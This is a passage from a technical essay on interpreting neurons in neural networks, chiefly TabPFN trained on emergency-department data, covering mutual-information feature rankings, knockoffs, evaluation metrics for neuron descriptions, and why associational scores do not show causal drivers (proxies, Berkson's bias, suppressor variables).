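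Even this definition gives 0.311 bits of redundancy for arrhythmia and hypertension, although the two conditions are independent in the example. It does so because they have identical relations with the neuron, so the pairwise data don't rule out that they carry the same information. Other researchers think that independent inputs cannot be redundant, which would make R zero, each unique part 0.311 bits and the synergy 0.189 bits. Many other definitions exist, and none is generally accepted. A report that two features are "mostly redundant" therefore needs to name the definition, since another one can lead to a different conclusion from the same neuron and data.

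The decomposition also grows quickly. Two features give four parts, three give 18 and four give 166, so a full decomposition of a top-four list would be longer than the original table of inputs. Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, consider it difficult to scale beyond three variables. They used O-information instead, a single number for a group of variables that is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For n variables Z1 to Zn, it is

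Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [ H(Zj) − H(all except Zj) ]

The two exclusive-or inputs and their neuron have a joint entropy of 2 bits. Each variable has an entropy of 1 bit and each pair has 2 bits, so their O-information is Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. For three copies of one fair coin flip, Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. Because O-information measures redundancy minus synergy, a group with large but equal amounts of both scores zero, as does a group of unrelated variables.

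Clauw and colleagues applied it to neurons and class labels in 20 small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They retrained only the neurons in the most synergistic groups and froze the rest. Accuracy fell less than when they chose neurons by individual mutual information, which did about as well as choosing at random. Each hidden layer had only 20 neurons, so the result may not hold for larger networks, but it is direct evidence that the units with the highest individual scores don't necessarily make the best group.

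### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are synthetic decoys for controlling the share of false picks in a list. The version called model-X works as follows.

1. Build a decoy for every feature, using only the features and not the activations. The decoys must imitate the real features so well that exchanging any feature with its decoy leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Score the features and the decoys in the same way.
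3. Subtract each decoy's score from its feature's score, and call the difference W.
4. Choose a tolerated share of false picks, q. Find the smallest threshold t, among the absolute values of W, at which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

5. List the features with W ≥ t.

A feature that adds nothing to the others is as likely to score below its decoy as above it. The number of features that score well below their decoys therefore estimates how many of those that score well above do so by chance. Suppose q is 0.1 and twelve features have a W of at least 0.05 bits. If no feature has a W of −0.05 or less, the ratio is (1 + 0)/12 = 0.083 and all twelve go on the list. If one does, the ratio is (1 + 1)/12 = 0.167, which exceeds q, so the threshold has to rise.

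A decoy keeps its feature's relations to the other columns, which the shuffling in the test for single features removes. The one-month visit feature would easily outscore its own shuffled copy because it overlaps with Q, but a good decoy of it overlaps with Q just as much and scores as well on average. Unlike shuffling, knockoffs therefore guard against picking features that merely repeat others. If the table contained an exact copy of Q, however, neither column would add any information to the other, and the method would treat both as false picks.

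In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used knockoffs to find units of a sparse autoencoder related to whether a sentence was positive or negative. The study therefore compared units with a concept and did not involve input features. The autoencoder had 32,768 units for layer 3 of the language model Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through the model and kept the 512 units with the highest average activation. The score for each unit or decoy was the absolute value of its coefficient in a logistic regression fitted to all 512 units and their 512 decoys.

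With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 units (about 25%) passed. Their average W was 0.363, which is 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rejected units, 0.067. Enkhbayar treats this ratio as a sign of clear separation, but a large ratio was to be expected because the threshold had already split the units by W.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the units carry no relevant signal. The method doesn't show this, since a unit can also miss the threshold if its signal is weak or if other units carry the same signal. Setting q = 0.1 limits the average share of false picks to 10% over many repetitions of the study. A single list can have a larger share, so the paper's suggestion that at most 10% of these 129 units are false picks doesn't follow.

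The guarantee also depends on the quality of the decoys. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which almost never produces an exact zero, but many autoencoder units are exactly zero for most inputs. The unit with the third-highest W, for example, was active for only 5.2% of the sentences. Hospital data would pose the same problem, because flags and counts are far from Gaussian. The study also used only one random seed and reports accuracy only on the training data (77.4%).

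The formula is a larger obstacle to a short feature list. Even if no decoy scores higher than its feature, the ratio is 1 divided by the number of features listed, so with q = 0.1 the method lists at least ten features or none. A list of three would require q to be at least 1/3, which means that on average up to a third of the picks could be false. Knockoffs are therefore better suited to screening thousands of units than to certifying a top three.

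### How many features to list

Neither TabPFN paper gives a reason for choosing the top three or the top four. A fixed number, written k, makes neurons easier to compare, but it leaves relevant features off some lists and puts irrelevant ones on others. The neuron that computes 2Q + L depends on only two features, so a top-three list would have to include a third that adds no information.

One alternative is to stop when the next feature adds no more information than chance would. To test this, we shuffle the candidate feature only among patients who have the same values for the features already listed, and see how often the shuffled feature adds as much as the real one. Each group needs enough patients, so for a rare concept the test will rarely work for more than a few steps. When the groups become too small, the list should end with a note that there were too few patients to continue.

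Another way to choose k is by prediction error. In the tests on MADELON and the handwriting data, Brown and colleagues chose the size of each feature set that gave the lowest error on separate validation data. For a neuron, we would predict the activation from the first feature, then the first two and so on, in patients not used for the ranking, and stop when the error no longer falls. The remaining error also shows how much the list leaves out. For unlabelled rows in TabPFN, the 64 features together could in principle predict the activation perfectly. If three features predict it poorly, they are a poor basis for describing the neuron, even if each has a significant score.

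A list without scores hides how much the choice of k mattered, whatever the rule for choosing it. Suppose one neuron's features score 0.50, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.05 bits, and another's score 0.09, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. Without scores, the two top-three lists look alike, even though the first neuron's scores drop sharply after the third feature and the second neuron's third and fourth features are tied. In the example with overlapping visits, low oxygen misses the top three by only 0.025 bits. A reader who saw it in fourth place, below three versions of the same fact, would have good reason to suspect it belonged on the list.

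Reporting the scores would also show how the published lists are ordered. Each of Knauer and Rodner's lists starts with a count of earlier hospital use, followed by triage measurements and then any chronic condition. Counts may have scored highest every time, but the same pattern would appear if the features followed the order of the table's columns. In that case, the first feature on a list isn't necessarily the one most closely associated with the neuron.

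## From a list of features to a description

For neuron 49, the procedure returned three feature names: hospitalisations in the last three months, oxygen saturation and the emergency severity index. Knauer and Rodner wrote that the neuron "may potentially encode" high triage acuity, low oxygen saturation and other features as signs of a chest injury from a transport accident. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of which parts of the network cause its predictions, describes their findings as correlational evidence. Even as a guess, their description goes well beyond what the scores can support.

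### The reading of neuron 49

| Part of the description | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The neuron has something to do with transport accidents | The search that selected the neuron |
| Among accident patients, its activation varies with oxygen saturation and triage level | The within-concept scores |
| Oxygen is low and triage is urgent | The reader, because mutual information has no sign |
| The patient has an injured chest | The reader, because neither code V nor the three features mention the chest |

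Code V records how an injury happened, not which part of the body it affected. Chest injuries have their own ICD codes, S20 to S29, so a direct check would be to calculate the mutual information between neuron 49 and those codes. TabPFN's inputs also include a flag for chest pain as the main complaint. This seems a more obvious sign of a chest injury than oxygen saturation, but it isn't among the top three features. Recent hospitalisations are on the list but have no clear connection with a new injury, and the description only covers them under "other features".

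Knauer and Rodner also used mutual information to pair the neuron with code V, so the direction is missing for accidents too. Neuron 49 could be less active in accident patients than in everyone else, which would be fine as long as the other directions match. If the activation is higher in accident patients, it should also rise as oxygen falls and as triage becomes more urgent, and if it is lower, it should fall in both cases. Assuming that none of the relations changes direction, there are eight possible combinations, and only two of them fit the description.

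Neuron 49 may instead track the predicted chance of admission, which would explain all three features at least as well. The task was to predict hospitalisation, and a patient with a recent hospital stay, low oxygen and urgent triage is likely to be admitted whatever the cause. To compare the two descriptions, we could plot the neuron's activation against TabPFN's predicted probability of admission, separately for patients with and without accidents. If the two plots look the same, the description doesn't need to mention accidents or chests.

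Readers can find a convincing story for almost any list. The list for neuron 113 had ICU admissions, heart rate and hypothyroidism, and the neuron was paired with congenital malformations and chromosomal abnormalities. Down's syndrome is a chromosomal abnormality that often comes with heart defects and hypothyroidism, so a reader with medical knowledge might conclude that the neuron encodes Down's syndrome. Neuron 78, like neuron 49, was paired with transport accidents. Its list includes respiration rate, which fits a chest injury as well as oxygen saturation does, but the neuron's link with accidents had a p-value of 0.89.

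Knauer and colleagues were more careful with neuron 145 and didn't describe a type of patient.

### Direction and shape

The missing direction is easy to recover from the data. For neuron 49 and oxygen saturation, the steps are:

1. Keep only the accident patients, since the score used only them.
2. Sort them into groups by oxygen saturation.
3. Calculate the average activation in each group and its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients.
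4. Plot the averages in order of oxygen saturation.

Groups of equal size work for many features but not for oxygen saturation, because most people's values are close to 100%. If 5% of the accident patients are below 92%, they make up only a quarter of the lowest fifth. It is better to give them their own group, even if its standard error is large. The plot may then show that the activation changes only between 96% and 100%. "Low oxygen saturation" would then be a poor description, even if the activation is higher at lower saturation.

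Averages can also miss a relation that mutual information detects. For example, half of the patients might have low oxygen and activations of −1 or 1, equally often, while the other half have an activation of 0. The average activation would be 0 in both groups, even though low oxygen and the activation share 1 bit of information. Plotting individual patients, or the quartiles of each group, would show the difference in spread. This pattern could arise if another input determines whether low oxygen raises or lowers the activation.

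A description that combines several features also needs a joint table. Here are the average activations of two invented neurons:

| | Neither sign | Low oxygen only | Urgent triage only | Both signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that adds up the signs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron that needs both signs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both neurons' activations rise with each sign, so separate plots for oxygen and triage would show the same directions for the two neurons. Only the second neuron responds specifically to the combination. In real data, some cells of this table may be nearly empty because nurses can consider oxygen saturation when they assign the severity index.

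### Predicting activations from a description

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that a description based on inputs should approximate the function that turns an input into the neuron's activation. Someone who has the description but has never seen the activations should therefore be able to predict them. *NeuronScope* defines a score for this. A simulator uses the description E to predict the activation â(x | E) for every input x in a held-out dataset, and the score is

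Score = Corr( â(x | E), a(x) )

where a(x) is the true activation and Corr is the Pearson correlation. Unlike mutual information, this score has a sign, so a description with the right features but the wrong directions gets a negative score.

For language models, the simulator is usually another language model. For a table, a simple rule is enough:

1. Split the patients into two parts before ranking any features, and keep all visits by the same patient together.
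2. Use only the first part to rank the features, plot them and write the description.
3. Turn the description into a rule that assigns each patient a number. For neuron 49, this could be 1 for accident patients with low oxygen and urgent triage, and 0 for everyone else.
4. Calculate the correlation between this number and the activation in the second part.

With TabPFN, the patients in the second part should be unlabelled rows, and the labelled rows should stay the same. Repeating the test with a new set of labelled rows would show whether the description applies beyond the original set.

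The second part should include patients without the concept. Suppose that 5% of patients have had a transport accident, a tenth of these have low oxygen, and a neuron is on for all accident patients. The description "transport accident" then has a correlation of 1 with the activation, while the more detailed "transport accident with low oxygen" has a correlation of only 0.31. The opposite problem arises if neuron 49 is just as active in pneumonia patients with low oxygen and urgent triage. A test on accident patients alone would not reveal this, and the description would wrongly restrict the neuron to injuries.

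A correlation is hard to judge without something to compare it with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, almost as high as the trained ones, which scored 0.90. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance.

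For neuron 49, the comparison could use random feature lists. We draw three inputs from the 61 that are not on the real list, because about 14% of lists drawn from all 64 would contain at least one of the real features. We give the three inputs to a reader along with code V, without mentioning that they are random. The reader writes a description, and we turn it into a rule and test it on the same held-out patients. We repeat this for a hundred lists and count how many of the random descriptions predict the activation better than the real one. Some random lists may do well because their features overlap with the real ones, so we should look at the best of them. We should also test the phrase "transport accident" as a description, to see whether the features add anything to it.

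Testing on new patients matters more when there are many possible descriptions to choose from. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* treats naming a neuron as the inverse of supervised learning. Supervised learning starts from labels and looks for a network that fits them, while naming starts from a network and looks for a label that fits. Both can overfit. For a score that averages values between 0 and 1 over n independent samples, such as accuracy, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality says that with 95% confidence none of K candidate descriptions is off by more than

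√( ln(2K/0.05) / (2n) )

With 100 patients, the margin is 0.14 for a single description chosen in advance and 0.27 for a search over all 41,664 sets of three features.

### Measures that reward the wrong description

The result of a predictive test depends on how we compare the predictions with the activations. Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 measures and illustrated the problem with a neuron that is active for pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the first three. They define recall as the share of active images that fit the description, and it is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron, and it is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number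 that do at least one of these. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat", so of these three measures, only intersection over union is highest for "pet" alone.

They turned this into two tests. The Missing Labels Test removes half of the right concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. The Extra Labels Test adds labels at random until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too generic. A good measure should give a lower score in both tests. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in idealised cases.

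In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose correct description was known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They checked how well each measure separated correct neuron–description pairs from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Here are the results for some of the measures, with the real neurons in the first two columns:

| Measure | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Separation of correct pairs |
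|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |

The top three passed, as did cosine similarity and the F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Rare concepts were the main reason for failure. When very few samples have the concept, doubling its labels hardly changes the AUC, because most samples are still correctly negative.

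These results rule out evaluating a description of neuron 49 by counting the chest injuries among the 20 patients with the highest activations. That count measures only recall, and "emergency patient" would get a perfect score. Adding some random patients doesn't solve the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues took half of their samples from the most active inputs and half at random, and correlation no longer passed their test because it fell in only 60.3% of cases when extra labels were added.

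Mutual information wasn't among the 18 measures, but it is easy to calculate for an ideal neuron that is on for exactly the 5% of patients with some diagnosis. The right description scores 0.286 bits. The score falls in both tests, to 0.119 bits when half of the labels are removed and to 0.186 bits when the number of labels is doubled. But the opposite description, "patients without the diagnosis", also scores 0.286 bits. Oikarinen and colleagues present passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure.

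### Letting an information measure choose the words

Other methods use mutual information to choose the words of the description instead of the input features. The best-known early example is MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, developed for image networks. It represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. For this set of regions, E, it looks for the phrase d with the highest pointwise mutual information:

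pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Pointwise mutual information is computed for one phrase and one set of regions, whereas ordinary mutual information averages over all possible pairs. The first term in pointwise mutual information is high if people would be likely to use the phrase for these regions. The second term lowers the score of phrases that people would use for almost any neuron.

Hernandez and colleagues estimated both probabilities with models trained on 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons and other units. The plain formula gave clumsy phrases because it penalised common words such as "the", so they multiplied the second term by 0.2 to weaken this penalty. Under the plain formula, a phrase that is 100 times rarer than another can win even if it is almost 100 times less likely for these regions. With the weight of 0.2, it can win only if it is less than 100^0.2 ≈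 2.5 times less likely.

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on four networks that were not in its training data and scored how similar its descriptions were to human ones. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 without the second term and 0.21 to 0.25 for NetDissect, an older method that picks one label from a fixed set. Among its mistakes, MILAN described brass instruments as noodle dishes. The test measures agreement with people who saw only the most active regions, so a description could score well and still be too generic. They call the test a sanity check and not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable for interpretability.

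Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, address a problem specific to text. Researchers often explain a unit of a sparse autoencoder by collecting the passages that activate it most. A text has only one topic but many local word patterns, so the collected passages tend to repeat a phrase instead of revealing a topic. For one unit, all five passages were "Provide step". Wu and colleagues call this frequency bias. Their method selects words from a fixed vocabulary, in which each word appears once however common it is. For a unit c, it chooses the set of words with the highest value of

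Σ p(w | c) log p(c | w)

where the sum runs over the words w in the set. A word contributes most if it is close to this unit's vector but not to the vectors of many other units.

The autoencoder had 65,536 units and used activations from layer 8 of the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues took the top ten words for each unit. A model from the GPT-4o family summarised them, and then judged in a separate conversation how relevant the words were:

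| Method | Explained, among units active in the validation texts | Explained, among all units |
|---|---|---|
| Words chosen by mutual information | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| Most activating passages | 59.2% | 23.2% |
| Most activating passages, with unimportant words masked | 38.8% | 15.1% |

The gap in the last column is large mostly because passage-based methods can't explain a unit that was never active. The figures imply that only about 39% of units were active in the validation texts. Wu and colleagues can describe the others because they calculate both probabilities from the similarity between a unit's vector and the model's output embeddings of words. This calculation uses no activations, so unlike the score of a feature list, its "mutual information" is not a measured association.

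The judge was also lenient. It gave its highest rating to the summary "Art evaluation and critique" for a unit whose words were "commonly", "impact", "cater", "widely", "normally", "gallery", "judge", "pros", "independent" and "accurately". Only "gallery" suggests art, much as only oxygen saturation suggests a chest. It would be useful to know how often the same judge approves summaries of ten random words.

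Both methods penalise descriptions that would fit many neurons, and feature lists could do the same. If the counts of earlier hospital use on Knauer and Rodner's lists score highly for most neurons in the network, they do little to distinguish neuron 49 from the others. Subtracting each feature's average score across all neurons would move the more distinctive features up the list. The original ranking would still be worth reporting, because a feature can be important to a neuron even if many other neurons respond to it.

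### Finding a neuron and naming it

Knauer and Rodner searched for a neuron associated with a concept, then used the concept to describe the neuron. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the neuron that best matches a concept may not be best described by that concept. For example, suppose a neuron is active in 100 patients, including all 20 accident patients and 95 of the 110 patients with any injury. Its F1-score is 0.33 for accidents and 0.90 for injuries. If every other neuron is worse at detecting accidents, a search for an accident neuron will return this one, although "injury" describes it much better.

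Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens in sparse autoencoders trained on artificial data with overlapping clusters, treating each cluster as a concept. They found the best group of units for each concept, then looked for the concept that best fitted that group. For "parent" concepts, whose units were jointly active in a region that also contained another whole concept, the second search returned a different concept in 83% of cases with one type of autoencoder and 80% with another. The figures were 2.5% and 4.8% for "child" concepts, which lay inside such a region but whose own regions contained no other concept.

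Zhang and colleagues also studied 36 autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, using the first letter of a word as the concept. The unit they matched to the letter b also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", where the b comes later. A rule for b scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1-score was only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. They think such units represent something like "the letter near the start". A wrong description can therefore score highly on a held-out test if the test data include too few of the cases where it fails.

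Selectivity gives the TabPFN search some protection against misnaming, because strong links with other diagnoses reduce a neuron's selectivity. But the earlier study calculated selectivity from ranks. Neuron 49 ranked seventh for accidents. If hundreds of neurons carry a lot of information about injuries, it could rank 500th for injuries and still share more information with them than with accidents. Its selectivity of 0.62 allows this, since rank 500 has a surprisal of only 1.5 and the neuron's surprisals for all other concepts add up to about 3.6. ConceptTracer avoids this problem by not using ranks, but it still compares only the concepts that a researcher supplies. "Likely to be admitted" is not an ICD code, so neither search could have suggested it as a name for neuron 49.

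## Why a high score does not show that a feature drives the neuron

A description can predict a neuron's activation in new patients even if the neuron doesn't use the features the description names. Suppose a neuron depends only on heart rate. Patients with a fever tend to have a fast heart rate, so "active in patients with a fever" would predict the activation fairly well. But changing only the temperature in a patient's data would not change the activation.

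### Three causal claims

The feature list for neuron 49 included oxygen saturation, and TabPFN was predicting hospitalisation. A reader might draw three causal conclusions:

- Oxygen saturation affects the neuron. If we changed a patient's recorded oxygen saturation and nothing else in the table, the activation would change.
- The neuron affects the prediction. If we changed the activation and let the later layers run, the predicted chance of admission would change.
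- Oxygen saturation affects the outcome. If a doctor raised the patient's oxygen level, the patient would be less likely to need a hospital bed.

The list doesn't establish any of these, and none of them follows from the others. A neuron can depend on oxygen saturation even if its activation has no effect on the later layers. Even if oxygen affects the neuron and the neuron affects the prediction, oxygen may have no overall effect on the prediction. For example, low oxygen could raise the activation of both neuron 49, which raises the predicted risk, and another neuron, which lowers it by the same amount.

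The prediction can also change without any change in the patient. If TabPFN predicts a higher risk for patients with many earlier hospital stays, deleting those stays from the record could lower the predicted risk, but the patient would be just as ill. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) warn against using explanations of a model to choose treatments, because treating a symptom can change the model's output without affecting the underlying disease.

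A feature list mainly describes how inputs relate to the neuron, so here a feature "drives" the neuron if changing the feature's entry in the table, with all other entries fixed, can change the activation.

### Where the diagnosis codes come in

In the causal graph for the TabPFN studies, the patient's condition affects the measurements at triage, which become inputs to the network. The network computes the activation from these inputs and the labelled example rows, and computes the prediction from its activations. The condition also affects which diagnosis code the patient receives. No arrow leads from the code to the activation, so the two are associated only because both depend on the patient's condition and history.

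According to the database's documentation, *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), staff record vital signs and severity at triage, and trained coders assign up to nine diagnosis codes for billing after the patient has left the emergency department. The code therefore can't affect the triage measurements. The measurements may affect the code, for instance if a low oxygen reading leads to an X-ray that reveals pneumonia, but this doesn't give the network access to the code. Strictly speaking, neuron 162, which Knauer and colleagues describe as responding to code E87, can only respond to inputs associated with whatever led the coder to choose that code.

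The network's inputs do include flags for chronic conditions, which Xie and colleagues built from the codes of hospital admissions within a period such as five years. Hospital stays are coded separately from emergency department visits. A patient admitted for heart failure two years ago may have a heart failure flag now and may well receive a heart failure code again after this visit, so a neuron that copies the flag would be associated with the new code. Neither TabPFN paper states whether its concepts came from the emergency codes or the hospital codes, but the network receives neither kind for the current visit if the flags use only earlier stays.

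It is also unclear what code V means in this data. MIMIC's *The diagnosis table* explains that the codes come from two versions of the ICD, and that a code's meaning depends on the version. V stands for transport accidents in ICD-10, but in ICD-9 it covers circumstances such as a history of cancer or long-term use of a medicine. Most ICD-9 codes start with a digit, and the 24 top-level codes are too few to include all the digits as well as the letters, so Knauer and Rodner probably converted the ICD-9 codes or left them out. If they left them out by keeping every code that starts with a letter, the ICD-9 V codes would have stayed in, and the accident patients would include people with long medical histories. That could explain why counts of earlier hospital use appear on the lists for V.

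### A feature the neuron never reads

A patient's condition affects many inputs at once, so the inputs are associated with each other. Suppose half of patients have a high heart rate (X1 = 1) and the neuron copies this input, so A = X1. Let X2 be a fever flag that agrees with X1 in 90% of patients. X1 scores 1 bit, and X2 scores 0.531 bits, as in the earlier case of guesses that are right 90% of the time. The neuron does not use X2, which scores above zero only because it is a proxy for X1.

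The true driver still ranks first in this example, but a proxy can rank above every driver. Suppose three vital signs are independent, each is abnormal in half of patients, and a neuron is on when at least two are abnormal. A nurse looks at the same three signs and marks the patient as urgent by the same rule. The neuron doesn't use the nurse's entry, but the entry always matches the activation, so it scores 1 bit. Each vital sign alone predicts the activation correctly 75% of the time and scores only 0.189 bits.

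Neuron 49's list contains both oxygen saturation and the emergency severity index, which staff assign based on the triage assessment. The neuron could depend on oxygen saturation, on the severity index, or on both. If it depends on only one, the other could still be listed as a proxy, so the same list is possible in all three cases.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain the problem as a confusion between observing a value and setting it. In the example with fever, the average activation is 0.9 among patients with a fever and 0.1 among the others. The difference arises because patients with a fever usually have a high heart rate. If we instead write "fever" in every row and leave the heart rates alone, the average activation is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 if we write "no fever" in every row. For a neuron that computes a function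 f of two inputs, the average after setting X2 to x is

E[A | do(X2 = x)] = E[f(X1, x)]

where "do" means that we set the value, and X1 keeps its usual distribution across all patients. Mutual information compares the activations of patients who already have different values of X2, so it measures what we would observe and not what we would get by setting X2.

Janzing and colleagues point out that a network's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things they represent affect each other in the world. We can therefore calculate the effect of changing an input without knowing whether fever raises heart rate or an infection causes both.

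They criticized a way of calculating Shapley values, which divide the difference between a model's output and its average output among the inputs. The calculation has to fill in values for the features it leaves out, drawing them either from samples that match the features it keeps or from all samples. Suppose a function returns X1, a fair coin flip recorded as 0 or 1, and X2 always equals X1. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Drawing from matching samples gives each input 0.25, while drawing from all samples gives 0.5 to X1 and nothing to X2.

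Janzing and colleagues also tested both options on linear functions, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data. They defined a feature's correct share as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Drawing from all samples gave better results, but for a linear function it reproduces this formula exactly, apart from sampling error. The result was therefore guaranteed, so the support for drawing from all samples comes from the causal argument rather than the experiments.

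### Associations created by choosing the samples

The within-concept score can also mislead because keeping only patients with a diagnosis can create an association between unrelated features. In the earlier example, arrhythmia (X1) and hypertension (X2) are independent, each is present in half of patients, and either one counts as circulatory disease. This time, the neuron copies X1.

Over all patients, X2 is independent of the activation and scores 0 bits. Keeping only the circulatory patients removes everyone with neither condition and leaves three equally common groups:

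| Arrhythmia, X1 | Hypertension, X2 | Activation, A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The activation is now 1 in two thirds of patients, so its entropy is 0.918 bits. If a patient has no hypertension, they must have arrhythmia, so the activation is certain to be 1. If they have hypertension, as two thirds do, the activation is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits, so X2 scores 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits.

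Epidemiologists call this selection effect Berkson's bias. Both features influence the diagnosis, which makes it a collider, and looking only at patients with the same diagnosis can make the features statistically dependent.

The effect matters for neuron 145, whose top four features among circulatory patients included arrhythmia and hypertension. In the example, hypertension has a within-concept score of 0.252 bits whether the neuron counts both conditions, as in the earlier version, or copies arrhythmia and ignores hypertension. The score for arrhythmia does differ (0.252 bits for the neuron that counts and 0.918 for the neuron that copies), but Knauer and colleagues report only that both features were in the top four.

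The size of the selection effect depends on how common the conditions are. If each is present in 20% of patients instead of half, the neuron that copies arrhythmia gives hypertension a score of 0.59 bits. Other causes of the diagnosis weaken the effect. Adding a third independent cause, also present in 20% of patients, lowers the score to 0.10 bits. Circulatory disease has many causes, so the effect on neuron 145's list may be small, but it can't be ruled out from the list.

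Comparing the score among positive samples with the score among negative samples doesn't help here. In the example, patients without the diagnosis have neither condition, so their activation is always 0 and every feature scores zero. The definition of the concept alone produces the high score among positive samples and the zero among negative ones, a pattern that would normally suggest a relation specific to the concept.

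Selecting the samples beforehand can also distort scores calculated over all of them. Knauer and Rodner dropped visits without codes and balanced their training sets by outcome. Suppose two independent flags are each present in 10% of patients, and the outcome occurs exactly when a patient has at least one of them. In a sample with equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, the flags have 0.04 bits of mutual information. If a neuron copies one flag, the other would then score 0.04 bits, even without any restriction to a concept. This would affect the TabPFN lists only if the researchers calculated the scores on the balanced rows, and they don't specify whether they did.

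### A feature the neuron reads but that scores zero

Ranking can also miss a driver. Let S and N be independent fair coins, where S is a signal and N is noise. The table contains two inputs, X1 = S + N and X2 = N, and the neuron computes

A = X1 − X2

| S | N | X1 | X2 | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The noise cancels, so the activation equals S. X2 scores 0 bits because the activation is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether X2 is 0 or 1. X1 scores 0.5 bits because the activation is determined when X1 is 0 or 2, but can be either 0 or 1 when X1 is 1. Yet in any row, raising X2 by 1 with X1 fixed lowers the activation by 1, and raising X1 by 1 with X2 fixed raises it by 1.

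X2 is called a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the activation on its own, but the neuron uses it to remove noise from another input. Because X1 is on the list, the researcher sees no sign that X2 is missing. With an exclusive-or neuron, both inputs score zero, and the researcher would at least notice that the list is empty.

A suppressor can have a large effect on the neuron and still score zero. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes a general version of the example, in which the noise can be stronger in one input than in the other. If the noise is ten times as strong in X1 as in X2, the neuron has to subtract 10 × X2 to remove it. Changing X2 by 1 then changes the activation by 10.

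Haufe and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model then needs age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual. A neuron that adjusted for age in this way could have blood pressure at the top of its list and age at the bottom. None of Knauer and Rodner's four lists includes age, but the four neurons could still depend on it.

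The subtraction example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which uses it to warn against the opposite mistake. One channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so the two weights are the same size. A researcher might conclude from the weights that the second channel also contains the brain signal, and a surgeon who relied on this could cut the wrong tissue. In another example from the paper, the second channel had a correlation of only 0.04 with the class, but the best classifier gave it twice the weight of the first. Using both channels raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

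The surgeon needs to know where the signal is, so measures of association are appropriate and weights are misleading. Someone who wants to know which inputs drive a neuron needs something like the weights, but a mutual-information list gives them associations.

### Changing the entry or changing the patient

So far, a feature has counted as a driver if changing its entry alone changes the activation. Changing the patient can give a different result. In the suppressor example, changing the noise N would change both X1 and X2 but not the activation.

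In the 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question whether it makes sense to say that a model "uses" a feature like X2. They object to methods that assign importance to suppressors, including Shapley values, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) and permutation importance (which measures how much performance drops when a feature is shuffled). They propose counting a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the prediction target. A mutual-information ranking meets this requirement if the activation is treated as the target, because any feature with a true score above zero is associated with the activation.

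This seems to conflict with Janzing and colleagues' view that a feature matters if the output depends on it, but the two groups have different aims. Haufe and colleagues want explanations that help people check data, make discoveries or choose treatments, and a suppressor can mislead people in all three tasks. Janzing and colleagues want to know what the function does with its inputs, so their definition is the right one for the claim that a feature drives a neuron.

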